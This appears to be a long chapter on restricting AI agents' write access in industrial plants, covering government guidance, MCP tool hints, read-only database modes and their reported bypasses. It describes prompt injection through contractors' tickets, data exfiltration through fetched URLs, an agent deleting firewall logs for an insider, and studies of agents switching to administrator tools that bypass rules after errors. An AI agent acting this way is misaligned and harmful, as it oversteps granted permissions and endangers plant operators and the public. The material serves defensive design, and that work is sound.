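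### The December 2025 guidance on AI in plants

Guidance from CISA and eight partners, from seven countries in all, covers machine learning, language models and agents in operational technology. It places language models mostly at Purdue levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The agencies prefer designs that push data out to an AI system, so that the system has no persistent access to the plant. Where the data must cross into business networks, they recommend one-way transfers and staging areas that keep an audit record. This amounts to level 1 access. NSA (2025), announcing the same guidance, lists pushing data to a separate AI system "where appropriate" among its main measures.

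The guidance gives the example of a machine learning system that predicts when equipment will need maintenance. The system has read-only access to the plant's data output and makes recommendations about downtime. The agencies suggest checking its predictions for statistical outliers, logging its inputs and outputs, and showing its performance on the operators' usual screens. Operators can feed recommendations from passive systems like this one into the plant's existing change management process, which corresponds to level 3.

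The agencies are more cautious about AI that controls equipment. They urge operators to limit active control without a human in the loop, partly because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. They also advise keeping a way to switch back to ordinary automation or manual operation. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants, because these models can produce plausible but false information.

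The guidance gives no test for what counts as a safety decision, so operators have to work that out themselves. Shutting off an overheating motor clearly counts. Changing an alarm threshold probably does too, since the operator's response depends on it. The guidance also doesn't specify what a human in the loop must know or do, which changes are minor enough to make without that person, or how tightly to limit active control. The maintenance example doesn't cover the harder case of an agent that reads contractors' notes and chooses its own tools.

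### The May 2026 guidance on agents

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* addresses agents based on language models more directly. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The six agencies tell organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access. In one of their scenarios, an agent that only needs to install software patches can write anywhere in the file system. An insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both, although the insider has no authority to delete logs.

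The agencies recommend separating duties by defining roles "such as 'Orchestrator', 'Reader' and 'Actuator'", with clear boundaries and expiry dates on delegated authority. They suggest requiring several agents to agree on moderate-stakes actions, and a person to also approve high-stakes ones. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. They also recommend increasing an agent's independence in stages and reducing it after failures.

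The guidance lists the three roles in a single bullet point without defining them. Their names imply that one agent plans, another reads and a third makes changes, but a designer at the pumping station would need much more detail. The guidance does not specify whether the Orchestrator may see the text that the Reader collects, or what form a message to the Actuator should take. If the Reader summarizes the contractor's ticket in free text and the Orchestrator passes the summary on, the instruction to raise the threshold can reach the Actuator. A message limited to a pump number and a pressure would leave less room for such an instruction. The guidance also does not specify whether the roles are three models with separate credentials or three prompts sharing one set, which would offer very different protection.

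Requiring several agents to agree has a related weakness. Stein points out that many agents run on the same underlying models, so one fault in a model can affect all of them. For example, three copies of an agent that read the same misleading ticket may agree because they all make the same mistake.

Neither document sets out intermediate levels of access or rules for moving a duty between levels. In the 2026 document, the agencies want agents confined to low-risk tasks but also describe approvals for high-stakes ones. They leave each organization to classify its own actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

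### How often agents change anything

How much withholding write access limits an agent depends partly on how much of its work is writing. In *EPISTEME* (2026), coding agents had to declare the purpose of every tool call. Across 400 completed runs by two models, 30% of 6,998 calls changed something, mostly by editing files. The agents declared 96.3% of their shell commands read-only, including those that ran tests.

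*Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) instead treats every shell command as a write, which would raise the share of writes in the *EPISTEME* runs from 30% to about 81%. Neither count is quite right. Many shell commands only list or search files, but the agents' own declarations are weak evidence of what a command did, and a test can execute any code it contains. An agent with an unrestricted shell has write access regardless of what share of its commands write.

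Reading and writing also tend to come at different times. In several of the configurations that *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* covers, reading made up 60% to 80% of calls in the first quarter of a task and almost none in the last. A simple restriction would therefore be to withhold write tools until the agent has finished investigating. But by then it has also read most of the outside text that might mislead it, so the restriction shortens the time in which the agent could make a harmful change but doesn't prevent it from acting on misleading text.

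Irreversible actions seem to be much rarer than writes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of all the calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Anthropic's own model classified the calls and often labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

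Even 0.8% of that sample is about 8,000 calls. The figure also counts calls individually, and most of them come from outside industry, with nearly half from software engineering. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives an example of what such a count can miss. An agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget, so the agent cancels the hotel but cannot get a refund for the flight. The paper also describes an agent that successfully withdraws an offer after a supplier has acted on it, which does not undo the supplier's actions. An operator can likewise restore an old pressure setpoint in seconds, but that does not repair a main that burst in the meantime.

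### The argument over tools and agents

People who wanted safer AI were debating whether to withhold the ability to act long before language models could call tools. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for withholding it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of a group that studied the dangers of advanced AI. His model was Google Maps, which displays a route and lets the driver decide whether to follow it. A very capable AI could likewise report which action best served a goal and how it reached that answer, and a person would decide what to do. He called this a "tool", in contrast to an "agent" that carries out the action itself, and argued that researchers worried about dangerous agents had neglected the alternative.

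The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that such restraint would be hard to maintain. Branwen argued that a person who has to review and carry out each recommendation is slow and expensive, so companies that remove that person will outcompete those that don't. Branwen also argued that agents will give better advice, because a system that can choose which data to collect, which calculations to run and which experiments to try will learn more than one that passively receives data.

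The evidence on agents supports both parts to some extent. Stein's download figures show developers moving toward tools that act, and the shift was larger among servers published by registered companies, where the share of action tools rose from 21% to 71%. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. For the second part, *EPISTEME* found that one of its models ran a check or a test directly after 73% of its changes. A read-only coding agent could suggest a repair but couldn't test whether it worked.

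Branwen's second argument has less force at a pumping station. An agent at level 1 cannot operate a pump, but it can choose its queries, run calculations and test ideas in a simulation, so it is far from passive. It cannot experiment on the live station, but the utility probably wouldn't let a new employee do that either. The economic argument is harder to answer, because restricting the agent does cause delays and take up staff time. Experienced users of Anthropic's agent also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as evidence that they were still supervising, and argues against requiring approval for every action. But it also notes that software is unusually easy to test and review before release. At a pumping station, an operator who interrupts the agent after a valve has closed may be too late.

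### From advice to control in Google's data centers

Google's data center cooling is an example of this economic pressure in a physical plant. In 2016, Google's AI company DeepMind announced a machine learning system that recommended settings for the pumps, chillers and cooling towers. In tests, it cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. Operators checked the recommendations and applied them.

Two years later, Gamble and Gao explained in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) why Google had moved to direct control. Operators had found that checking and applying the recommendations took too much effort, and they wanted the savings without the manual work. In the new version, a cloud system collected readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predicted how combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the system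 picked the best combination that met the safety constraints. It sent these settings to the data center, where the local control system checked them again before applying them.

The cooling system therefore moved from level 3 to level 5, with substantial limits. Operators defined the permitted range for each setting, the system discarded low-confidence actions, and staff could switch back to conventional control at any time. Gamble and Gao reported average energy savings of around 30%, and acknowledged that they had kept the system within bounds too narrow to allow the most efficient settings.

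This is good evidence that operators will ask to remove a restriction that creates tedious work, but weaker evidence that a language model agent could safely have the same access. The cooling system took numbers as input and output numbers for a fixed list of settings, so nobody could hide an instruction for it in a maintenance ticket. The local control system could also check that each value was within a range.

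### What vendors offer in plants

Industrial vendors have followed a similar division. The Japanese automation company Yokogawa announced in 2022 that an AI system had controlled a distillation process at a chemical plant for 35 days without human intervention, and the plant's owner formally adopted it in 2023. Like Google's system, it used reinforcement learning on process measurements to adjust a small number of valves. Vendors started lower on the scale with language models. Siemens' Industrial Copilot, which went on sale in 2024, drafts controller code (level 3) from a description in ordinary language, and an engineer checks the code before loading it.

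A utility may also acquire AI without choosing its level of access. CISA notes that some industrial devices now include AI that may need an internet connection, and that some controllers run small models to detect anomalies or balance loads. It expects more devices to include AI that can modify control. The agencies advise buyers to require disclosure of these features from vendors, ask whether the product can run without continuous access to the vendor's cloud, and keep the ability to turn the AI off. Otherwise, a replacement pump controller could introduce level 5 access without anyone at the utility deciding to grant it.

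Lee (2026) warns in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are extending security monitoring to their plants. Lee runs Dragos, which sells such monitoring, and so has a commercial interest in the warning.

If the pumping station's managers wanted to move one duty up, the pressure setpoint would be the best candidate. Small adjustments through the day could save energy, engineers can state a safe range and step size, and a relief valve provides a backstop. But that job doesn't need a language model. The utility could give it to a numerical optimizer that reads only sensors and works within limits that the controller enforces, and leave the agent to explain the results to the planner. The agent, which reads contractors' tickets, would still have no way to change the pressure.

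## Sorting tools into reads and writes

The access levels depend on the utility knowing which tools can write. If it assigns a duty to level 1 and a tool for that duty can also change something, the agent gains write access that nobody decided to grant.

A tool's name is a poor guide to what it can do. The name `assign_copilot_to_issue`, from GitHub's MCP server (GitHub, 2026), suggests a small edit to a record, but the tool starts a coding agent on the issue and accepts custom instructions for that agent. The rule of classifying a plant's asset management systems by what they can do also suits tools.

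### Four questions about effects

Someone who can read a tool's code, or test it away from live equipment, should answer four questions about it.

1. Does it change stored state? This includes files, records, settings and the condition of a machine.
2. Does it send anything outside? A request to a stranger's website counts, as does a text to a colleague.
3. Can someone undo the change? The answer should cover the consequences as well as the setting itself.
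4. Could its output contain untrusted content? This depends on who can write the material, whoever owns the database that holds it.

A tool that changes stored state or sends something outside is a write. The harder a write is to undo, the more checking it needs. Tools that return untrusted content need a separate label, because even a tool that only reads can bring in a stranger's instructions. Once the agent has read untrusted content, its session is tainted, and the utility may want stricter rules for every later call.

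The answers have to cover every input the tool accepts and everything its credentials permit. A database tool is a write if any query can change a record, even if the agent has only used it for lookups. When nobody is sure, the cautious answer is better. The answers can also become outdated, because Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, allows a server's list of tools to change. An auditor should therefore note which version the answers describe.

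### Command-query separation

Programmers have tried to separate reads from writes inside their own code. Fowler (2005), in *Command Query Separation*, credits the idea to Bertrand Meyer, designer of the Eiffel programming language. Each operation is either a query, which returns a result without changing the system's observable state, or a command, which changes the state and returns nothing. Programmers can therefore tell the two apart by whether they return a value, and can call queries freely and in any order.

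Some useful operations break the rule. A stack is a list from which programs take the most recently added item, and the usual operation both removes and returns it. Meyer preferred to split this operation in two, but Fowler was willing to make an exception. Splitting can even cause errors when several programs share a list of jobs, because two of them can take the same job if both read it before either removes it.

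The word "observable" is harder to define. A query might count how often other code calls it, which changes a number in memory without affecting any result. In a comment on Adams's *Referential transparency* (2007), Meyer wrote that a compiler could easily enforce a strict rule by prohibiting every assignment and every call to a routine that makes one. But that would also prohibit the harmless counter and a function that moves to an item in a list, reads it and moves back. Meyer thought the real difficulty was "deciding what we want in the first place." Without such a check, callers have to trust the programmer who labels a routine a query.

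Meyer also opposed adding a keyword to mark routines that change nothing. In *If I’m not pure, at least my functions are*, Meyer proposed specifying what each routine may change, with everything else staying the same. This is a good format for an audit of tools, because a reviewer learns much more from "changes the pressure setpoint of one pump and nothing else" than from "write".

### Safe methods in HTTP

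The web applies a similar division across systems with different owners. Every HTTP request names a method, such as GET to retrieve a page or POST to submit a form. *HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110; Fielding, 2022), the current standard, defines GET and three other methods as "safe", meaning that the client neither requests nor expects any change on the server. Search engines can therefore follow links automatically, and browsers can load pages in advance, on the assumption that this won't cause harm.

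The server may still do more than the client requested. Most servers record each request in a log, which can eventually fill the storage and make the server fail. Following an advertisement often results in a charge to the advertiser. Fielding treats both kinds of request as safe because the client did not ask for those effects and is not accountable for them.

A site's owner can also build an address ending in "page?do=delete" that deletes something when a client sends it a GET request. The standard requires the owner to disable this, but the protocol cannot prevent the deletion, and a search engine that visits every link would trigger it. A Modbus filter also relies on the device to treat a read code as a read, but engineers can test the few devices in their plant, while an agent with a web tool can reach sites whose owners nobody at the utility knows.

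### The four MCP hints

MCP has had its own labels since March 2025. A server can attach four true-or-false hints to each tool:

| Hint | Default | Meaning if true |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | False | The tool does not modify its environment |
| Destructive | True | It may delete or overwrite things, beyond adding new ones |
| Idempotent | False | Repeating the same call has no further effect |
| Open-world | True | It deals with external entities, such as websites |

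The defaults are cautious. A client that follows them treats an unlabeled tool as one that can write, may be destructive, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with the outside world.

In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol maintainers published an account of how the hints came about and what they can do. During the original review, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it could not trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore hints from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call every label a hint, require clients to distrust hints by default, and let each client decide how much weight to give them.

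The hints only partly cover the four questions. A tool that sends email can count as non-destructive because it deletes nothing, but the sender cannot take the message back. Overwriting a file that has a backup is destructive but easy to undo. The open-world hint combines sending data out with bringing untrusted content in, and it does not always cover untrusted content in a company's own systems. For example, the pumping station's ticket database is a closed set of records, but contractors write some of them.

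According to the maintainers, a client can use hints from a trusted server to skip confirmation for a read-only tool or show a warning before running a destructive one. It can also use them in rules, such as blocking open-world tools once a session has accessed private data. Hints cannot make a model resist prompt injection, and a server can falsely label a tool that deletes files as read-only. The maintainers recommend network controls or an isolated environment when a guarantee is needed.

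A correct label can also mislead, because a tool's risk depends on what else is in the session. *MCP Tool Annotations* (Nuri, 2025) describes a server for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. With three groups of tools enabled, the server offers 23 tools, and its read-only setting reduces them to 15. One of the remaining tools returns the server's configuration, including credentials. If the agent also has a shell, it can use those credentials to make changes through another program. Some combinations of tools can leak data even when every tool only reads.

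Nuri's example also shows why blocking destructive tools is not enough. A separate setting hides the six destructive tools but leaves available two that start or install new software, because these only add something. An auditor would classify both tools as writes, and the new software could do considerable damage.

### How clients use the hints

In an October 2026 update, Nuri found that most clients in a comparison used the read-only hint to skip confirmation prompts. A false read-only label from a trusted server therefore removes the prompt where a person might have noticed the problem.

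Clients also vary in how they handle missing hints. ChatGPT treats a tool without a read-only hint as a write that needs confirmation, which matches the defaults. Microsoft's code editor VS Code asks users to review outside content only if the server has explicitly marked the tool open-world. One mode of Goose, an open-source agent, lets the model judge unlabeled tools, even though the labels were supposed to restrict the model.

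Tools often lack hints. Until May 2026, only one of the 18 tools in the protocol's own example server had any, according to olaservo's proposal to label the rest, *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (2026). Coverage may improve, because Anthropic and OpenAI now require hints before they list a server in their directories, and Nuri reports that such directories reject servers whose hints don't match their tools. But directory review doesn't cover servers that a company installs from elsewhere.

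### GitHub's read-only mode

A server can also enforce the labels itself. In read-only mode, GitHub's server offers the agent only read tools, even if the user's configuration requests write tools by name. Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* reproduces server code that checks each tool's read-only hint and excludes any tool without one. If a developer forgets the label, the agent therefore loses a possibly useful tool, but a write tool wrongly labeled read-only would still get through.

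This mode is one of the simplest ways to remove write tools, but according to the March account, only about 17% of users enable it. The figure does not show why the others leave it off. Many use GitHub to write code and need to save their work, and some may restrict the agent in other ways.

A separate "lockdown" mode filters untrusted content. For public repositories, the server checks whether the person who wrote an issue or comment has permission to change the code, and withholds the material if they don't. The pumping station could likewise hide contractors' notes from its agent. That would have blocked the instruction to raise the alarm threshold, but also the news that someone had recently replaced a bearing in Pump 2.

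### New hints under discussion

As of October 2026, the protocol still had the same four hints with the same defaults, and Nuri found that the maintainers had accepted none of the proposed additions. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which covers the July revision, lists no changes to the hints. An interest group with members from GitHub, OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies is reviewing the proposals, but under Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, it can recommend changes but not adopt them.

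The charter lists four drafts, two of which would help with sorting. One, from GitHub and OpenAI staff, would add labels to a tool's results. A summary in Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862* lists labels for sensitive, private and open-world data, for malicious activity and for the data's source. Each item in a mixed result could have its own label, so a search could mark a contractor's ticket differently from an employee's. The other draft would add a check before a call runs, which could help with tools whose effects depend on their inputs. Both would still rely on the server to label its own tools or data honestly.

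### Tools that are hard to sort

General-purpose tools can read or write, depending on their input. For example, the `execute_sql` tool in the MCP specification accepts any database command, a shell can run any program, and a browser can display a bank balance or transfer the money. The only sound label for such a tool is "write". Checking that a database command starts with `SELECT` is not enough, because a `SELECT` command can call functions that write, and similar checks have failed in database servers that relied on them.

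Nuri recommends splitting a tool if its inputs determine whether it reads or writes. GitHub does this for its automated jobs, with one tool to fetch a job's details and another to start or otherwise control a job. The utility could replace free-form database queries with a tool that accepts a pump number and returns that pump's record. This is somewhat less flexible, since someone has to write a new tool for each new kind of question.

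Some requests for data have side effects. A paid data service charges for each request, and asking for a report may start a job that runs for an hour. Both change stored state (an account balance or a job queue), so they are writes even if the agent needed only the answer. A large query that only slows the history server can remain a read, but it needs a limit on size and frequency. Disruptive network scans are an extreme case, in which the equipment cannot handle the queries.

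Saving a note to the agent's own memory is a write if the note persists after the session, because it can influence later sessions, possibly with different users. Notes that disappear when the session ends are part of the agent's work. If the agent copies the contractor's instruction into persistent memory, it can read the instruction back in a session next month without opening the ticket. Nuri gives a local memory store as an example of a closed domain, so an open-world hint of "false" would be correct for that tool, but its output could still contain untrusted content.

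Other tools read and write in one step, like the Modbus function code that does both to registers. Opening a ticket, for example, might mark it as read and lead the planner to think someone has dealt with it. If the utility cannot turn that behavior off, the tool counts as a write.

### The pumping station's twelve tools

The table classifies the tools as the utility first installed them, before it restricted any duties. It assumes that the asset database tool accepts only a pump number and that only employees can edit the records.

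| Tool | Changes stored state? | Sends anything outside? | Can someone undo it? | Untrusted output? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read sensor history | No | No | Nothing to undo | No | Read |
| Read the alarm log | No | No | Nothing to undo | No | Read |
| Read maintenance tickets | No | No | Nothing to undo | Yes | Read, taints session |
| Query the asset database | No | No | Nothing to undo | No | Read |
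| Fetch web pages | Possibly, at the site | Yes, the address it requests | No | Yes | Write, taints session |
| Run shell commands | Yes | Yes, if it has a network connection | Not always | Yes | Write, taints session |
| Draft a work order | Yes, a saved draft | Yes, to the planner | Yes | No | Write |
| Submit a work order | Yes | Yes, to the maintenance team | Until the crew starts | No | Write |
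| Message the shift operator | Only the display | Yes, to the operator | No | No | Write |
| Change a pump setpoint | Yes | No | The setting, but not any damage | No | Write |
| Restart a pump | Yes | No | Not any damage to the motor | No | Write |
| Edit an alarm threshold | Yes | No | The setting, but not a missed alarm | No | Write |

Only four of the twelve tools are reads, and one of those can taint the session. Nine of the twelve are fairly easy to classify, but web fetch, the shell and the message to the operator are harder.

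A tool that fetches manuals from the web can also send data out, even though a server could honestly label it read-only. The agent chooses the address and the remote site receives it, so an agent following a malicious instruction could put the station's pressure readings in the address. Fielding gives a related warning that web forms using GET can expose sensitive data by placing it in the address. Limiting the tool to manufacturers' sites would reduce the number of recipients. Using the stored manuals that the utility chose for level 1 would eliminate outside recipients, so looking up a manual would be an ordinary read.

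The shell's class depends more on where it runs than on the tool itself. On the agent's original server, a command could delete files, contact other machines or use any credentials it found. In the isolated workspace chosen for level 5, the same command is still a write, but it can damage only the workspace. Isolation doesn't make the command's output trustworthy, because it can still print text from a contractor's ticket.

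The message to the operator changes no equipment and may be the most useful thing the agent does. "Pump 2's motor has warmed by six degrees this week" is a report, while "Raise Pump 2's alarm threshold" is a recommendation that could lead to a dangerous change. Both go through the same tool, and many messages would mix the two. The utility could allow only a fixed form with a pump number, a measurement and a time, but the agent then couldn't explain what might be wrong. Treating every message as a write is simpler and accounts for what the operator might do in response.

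### Comparison with a controller's commands

Because a published standard defines the common Modbus codes, engineers at different plants can use much the same list of read codes. MCP standardizes the format of a tool call but leaves each tool's name and effect to its author. Sorting all the public tools that Stein counted would therefore take many separate judgments, though a single utility would need to make only a few.

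The specification has each tool declare the format of its inputs and requires servers to validate them, so a well-designed tool can be about as easy to filter as a Modbus write. A setpoint tool, for example, could accept only a pump number and a pressure within a stated range. The utility could restrict eight of the twelve tools this way, including all three pump commands. The other four fetch pages, run shell commands, draft work orders and message the operator, and they need text or addresses that nobody can list in advance. A filter for those tools would have to judge the content of each call, which a Modbus filter never has to do.

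## Enforcing read-only access outside the model

Once the utility has sorted its tools, it knows which calls to refuse, but it still needs a way to refuse them. It can put a read-only rule in the agent's prompt or tool list, the tool server, the credential, the target system's permissions or the network. In each location, the rule relies on different people and software to work.

| Location of the rule | What stops a write | Who or what must be honest or correct |
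|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The model declines to make the call | The model, on every call, whatever text it has read |
| Client's tool list | The agent has no write tool to call | The tools' labels and the client, and nobody may add a general-purpose tool such as a shell |
| Tool server | A check in the server's code | The server's author, for every input the tool accepts |
| Credential | The service that receives it | The person who chose its scope, and everyone who stores other credentials within the agent's reach |
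| Database role or operating system | The database or operating system itself | The administrator who set the permissions |
| Network | A firewall or gateway | The engineers who mapped the routes |

*Authorization Architectures* has software outside the model decide whether to allow a call, using the model's output as one input. A rule in the prompt does not meet that standard, because the model that proposes the call also applies the rule.

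### Why instructions in the prompt are weak

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, measured how often agents choose a more powerful tool than a task needs. They created 544 simulated tasks in areas such as databases, healthcare and infrastructure. Each task came with six tools, three with ordinary privileges and three with higher ones. A high-privilege tool might skip a validation step or use an administrator's authority. Two AI judges and then human reviewers checked that each tool could complete the task alone, so agents never needed a high-privilege one.

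The researchers also simulated small failures common in real systems. The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, and retrying it succeeded. The high-privilege tools always worked the first time. In one task, a user asked the agent to enroll a student in a biology course. The ordinary enrollment tool was briefly unavailable, and the agent, running on the small model Qwen3-4B, switched to an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrollment rules. It could have tried again or used either of the other two ordinary tools.

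Yang and colleagues counted a run as over-privileged if the agent used a high-privilege tool before it had tried all three ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made agents much more likely to use high-privilege tools. GPT-5.2 chose one first in only 5 tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after one ordinary tool failed and in 35 after two failed. The tests did not include attacks, so the results do not show the further effect of prompt injection.

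*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reran all the tasks on eight models in October 2026. In one version, the prompt told the agent to follow least privilege and to retry a failed tool, or try others at the same level, before using a more powerful one. In another, each tool's description ended with a label giving its type of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10. A third used both the prompt instructions and the labels.

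They also found that the original measure does not count an agent that tries each ordinary tool once and then switches to a high-privilege one, even though a second call to any of the ordinary tools would have worked. The following table therefore shows the share of tasks in which the agent used a high-privilege tool at any point.

| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
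| Qwen3-8B | 70.4% | 66.7% | 71.7% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 87.7% | 85.5% | 74.4% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 71.3% | 67.3% | 51.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 76.5% | 69.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 73.0% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

Using both helped every model, but five of the eight still used a high-privilege tool in more than a third of tasks. Labels alone often only postponed the switch to a high-privilege tool. On Qwen3.5-397B, they cut the share of tasks in which the agent switched early from 38.4% to 19.1%, but the agent used a high-privilege tool at some point almost as often as before. Labels giving each tool's typical response time did not reduce early switching on any model, so the content of the labels mattered.

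Llama and Claude had low completion rates for different reasons. After an error, Llama often called a tool that did not exist, and with privilege labels it completed only 45.2% of tasks, down from 82.0%. Claude usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. A plant operator might well prefer this behavior, but it meant Claude completed only 19.9% of tasks without help.

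The rates depend heavily on how the researchers ran the tests. On the original measure, Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.9% in the first study and 12.9% in the second. Newer models may do better, but even GPT-5.2's best result, 2.4%, would be too high for a rule that protects a pump. At that rate, an agent that handled 50 such tasks a day would use a high-privilege tool about once a day.

Training has had mixed results. Yang and colleagues tested AgentAlign, a method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests. It reduced Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behavior from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training models to follow least privilege worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0% with little loss of general ability. However, the training tasks resembled the test tasks. In both, ordinary tools failed once and then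 worked, so the improvement may be smaller in a real workplace.

A similar failure could occur at the pumping station. If the history copy were briefly unavailable, an agent with access to an engineer's login might use that login to query the live SCADA server. An instruction not to do so is worth including, but the utility should assume the agent will sometimes ignore it.

### Leaving tools off the list

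An agent cannot call a tool that its client does not offer. If Yang and colleagues had removed the three high-privilege tools from each task, the rate of over-privileged choices would have been zero. Shortening the list also takes little work and gives the model fewer descriptions to process.

However, the list only limits calls that go through it, so it gives little protection if it includes an unrestricted shell. The list can also grow, and *Authorization Architectures* recommends that someone reapprove the agent's access whenever a tool is added or the inputs a tool accepts change.

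A company with many tool servers can enforce its rules at a gateway between the agents and the servers, so that it doesn't have to rely on every client to enforce them. Cloudflare's *WriteGuard* describes a portal that connects the company's agents to 27 internal servers, up from 13 in April 2026. All 27 began as read-only. A gateway works only if the agents have no other route to the servers.

### Read-only modes that allowed writes

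Many tool servers have a read-only mode in which their own code checks each request. If a tool accepts arbitrary database queries, the server has to determine from the text of each query whether it would change anything, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to bypass these checks.

Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) examined Anthropic's reference server for the PostgreSQL database. The server ran each query inside a read-only transaction, which blocks all writes until it ends. But the server accepted several statements in a single query, so one statement could end the transaction and the next would run with the full permissions of the server's database account. An attacker only had to get the agent to pass on such a query, for example by asking a company's chatbot to run it. The fix was to use prepared statements, which allow only one statement per query, and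 to close the connection after each call.

A researcher had reported this flaw in November 2024, eight days after the server's first release, and Datadog Security Labs found it independently the following April. Anthropic fixed the source code in May 2025 and archived the project, but the fix did not reach the published package. In August, that package still had about 21,000 downloads a week. Some may have been automated, but many users had probably not noticed the problem.

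In September 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) disclosed flaws in two of its open-source servers. *CVE-2026-85787* (AWS, 2026) concerns a PostgreSQL server that checked queries against an incomplete list of forbidden inputs, so a crafted query could change data. Five days later, *CVE-2026-87911* (AWS, 2026) described a more serious flaw in the same server's default read-only mode. If the server's database account had enough privileges, a query could run commands on the computer that hosted the database.

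The third bulletin, AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026), covers a MySQL server whose check could miss a forbidden statement if the query contained certain comments. AWS has fixed all three flaws in newer versions, but it calls the MySQL server's read-only mode "a best-effort safeguard" and says "the effective boundary is the permissions of the configured MySQL user."

Maximilian Hildebrand, an independent penetration tester, found similar problems on a larger scale. Vivek (2026), in *MCP Servers for SQL*, summarizes the results that Hildebrand published in July 2026, which include ways around the read-only protection of 14 servers. MariaDB's official server was one of them. The flaws fell into three groups:

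| Flaw | Fix |
|---|---|
| A list of forbidden commands omits some that can make changes | Permit only known kinds of query and refuse the rest |
| The check overlooks a second statement in the same query | Analyze the whole query with a real SQL parser and accept only one statement |
| The server pastes a tool's inputs directly into a database command | Send the inputs separately, as values that the database will not execute |

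In at least one case, Hildebrand combined flaws to run code on a PostgreSQL host. Vivek, whose company sells database reporting software, does not say how many servers passed, so the 14 cases do not show how common the problem is.

Akamai, an internet security company, found that a server for the Pinot database checked only whether a query began with `SELECT`. OSV's *CVE-2025-59333* describes a similar weakness in a server for several types of database. More elaborate protection has also failed. Postgres MCP Pro's restricted mode combined read-only transactions with a list of permitted statements, but Callahan's *Postgres MCP Pro Restricted-Mode Bypass Exposes the Gap in AI Database Security* reports a flaw, with a severity score of 9.2, that made it possible to bypass both.

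A flaw can also persist across several releases. In *CVE-2026-48774*, Sawicki used a query tool meant to be read-only to rename a table in three official versions of ProxySQL, which relays queries to MySQL databases.

Unlike a Modbus filter, a query checker has to predict how a database will interpret a whole language. If the two interpret the same text differently, a write may get through, so the checker's author has to anticipate every difference an attacker could exploit.

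### A database role that cannot write

The usual remedy is to connect the tool server to the database through a role that has no permission to write. A role is an account with its own permissions. The database checks those permissions when it executes a statement, so enforcement does not depend on another program correctly predicting what the statement will do. Even if a malicious query gets past the tool server, the database rejects the write.

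For read-only use of PostgreSQL, AWS recommends that administrators grant the role permission only to connect, to use the relevant schemas (groups of tables), and to select data from them. They should also make read-only transactions the role's default. They should never connect the server as a superuser, because a superuser can bypass restrictions on individual rows, read stored credentials, and end other users' sessions.

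The role's permissions matter more than the read-only default, since a session can usually change that default itself. An auditor should also check which stored functions the role can call. Some functions run with their owner's permissions, so a role that cannot write directly may be able to write by calling one.

Even under a restricted role, one call can interfere with others. In Anthropic's server, successive calls could share a connection, and Datadog Security Labs showed that one call could set a time limit so short that other users' queries failed. At the pumping station, this could leave the planner without sensor history during a fault. Closing the connection after each call prevents this.

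The utility would need a separate role for each source: one for the copied sensor history and alarm log, another for tickets and a third for the asset database. Then a flaw in the ticket tool would not expose the other two. The tool servers' own checks are still useful because they catch many mistakes early, and AWS recommends using both.

### Google Cloud's deny policies

Cloud providers can refuse a tool call before it reaches the tool. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* explains how to do this with a deny policy, a rule that blocks certain requests for everyone it covers. In Google's example, the policy blocks any tool call unless the attribute `tool.isReadOnly` is true, and a missing attribute counts as false. The agent's software receives an error when a call is blocked.

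An administrator can apply the policy to one project, a folder of projects or the whole organization. A developer who adds a new write tool to a project therefore cannot make it available to an agent by accident. A second attribute identifies the client application that made the call, so the administrator can write rules for particular agents.

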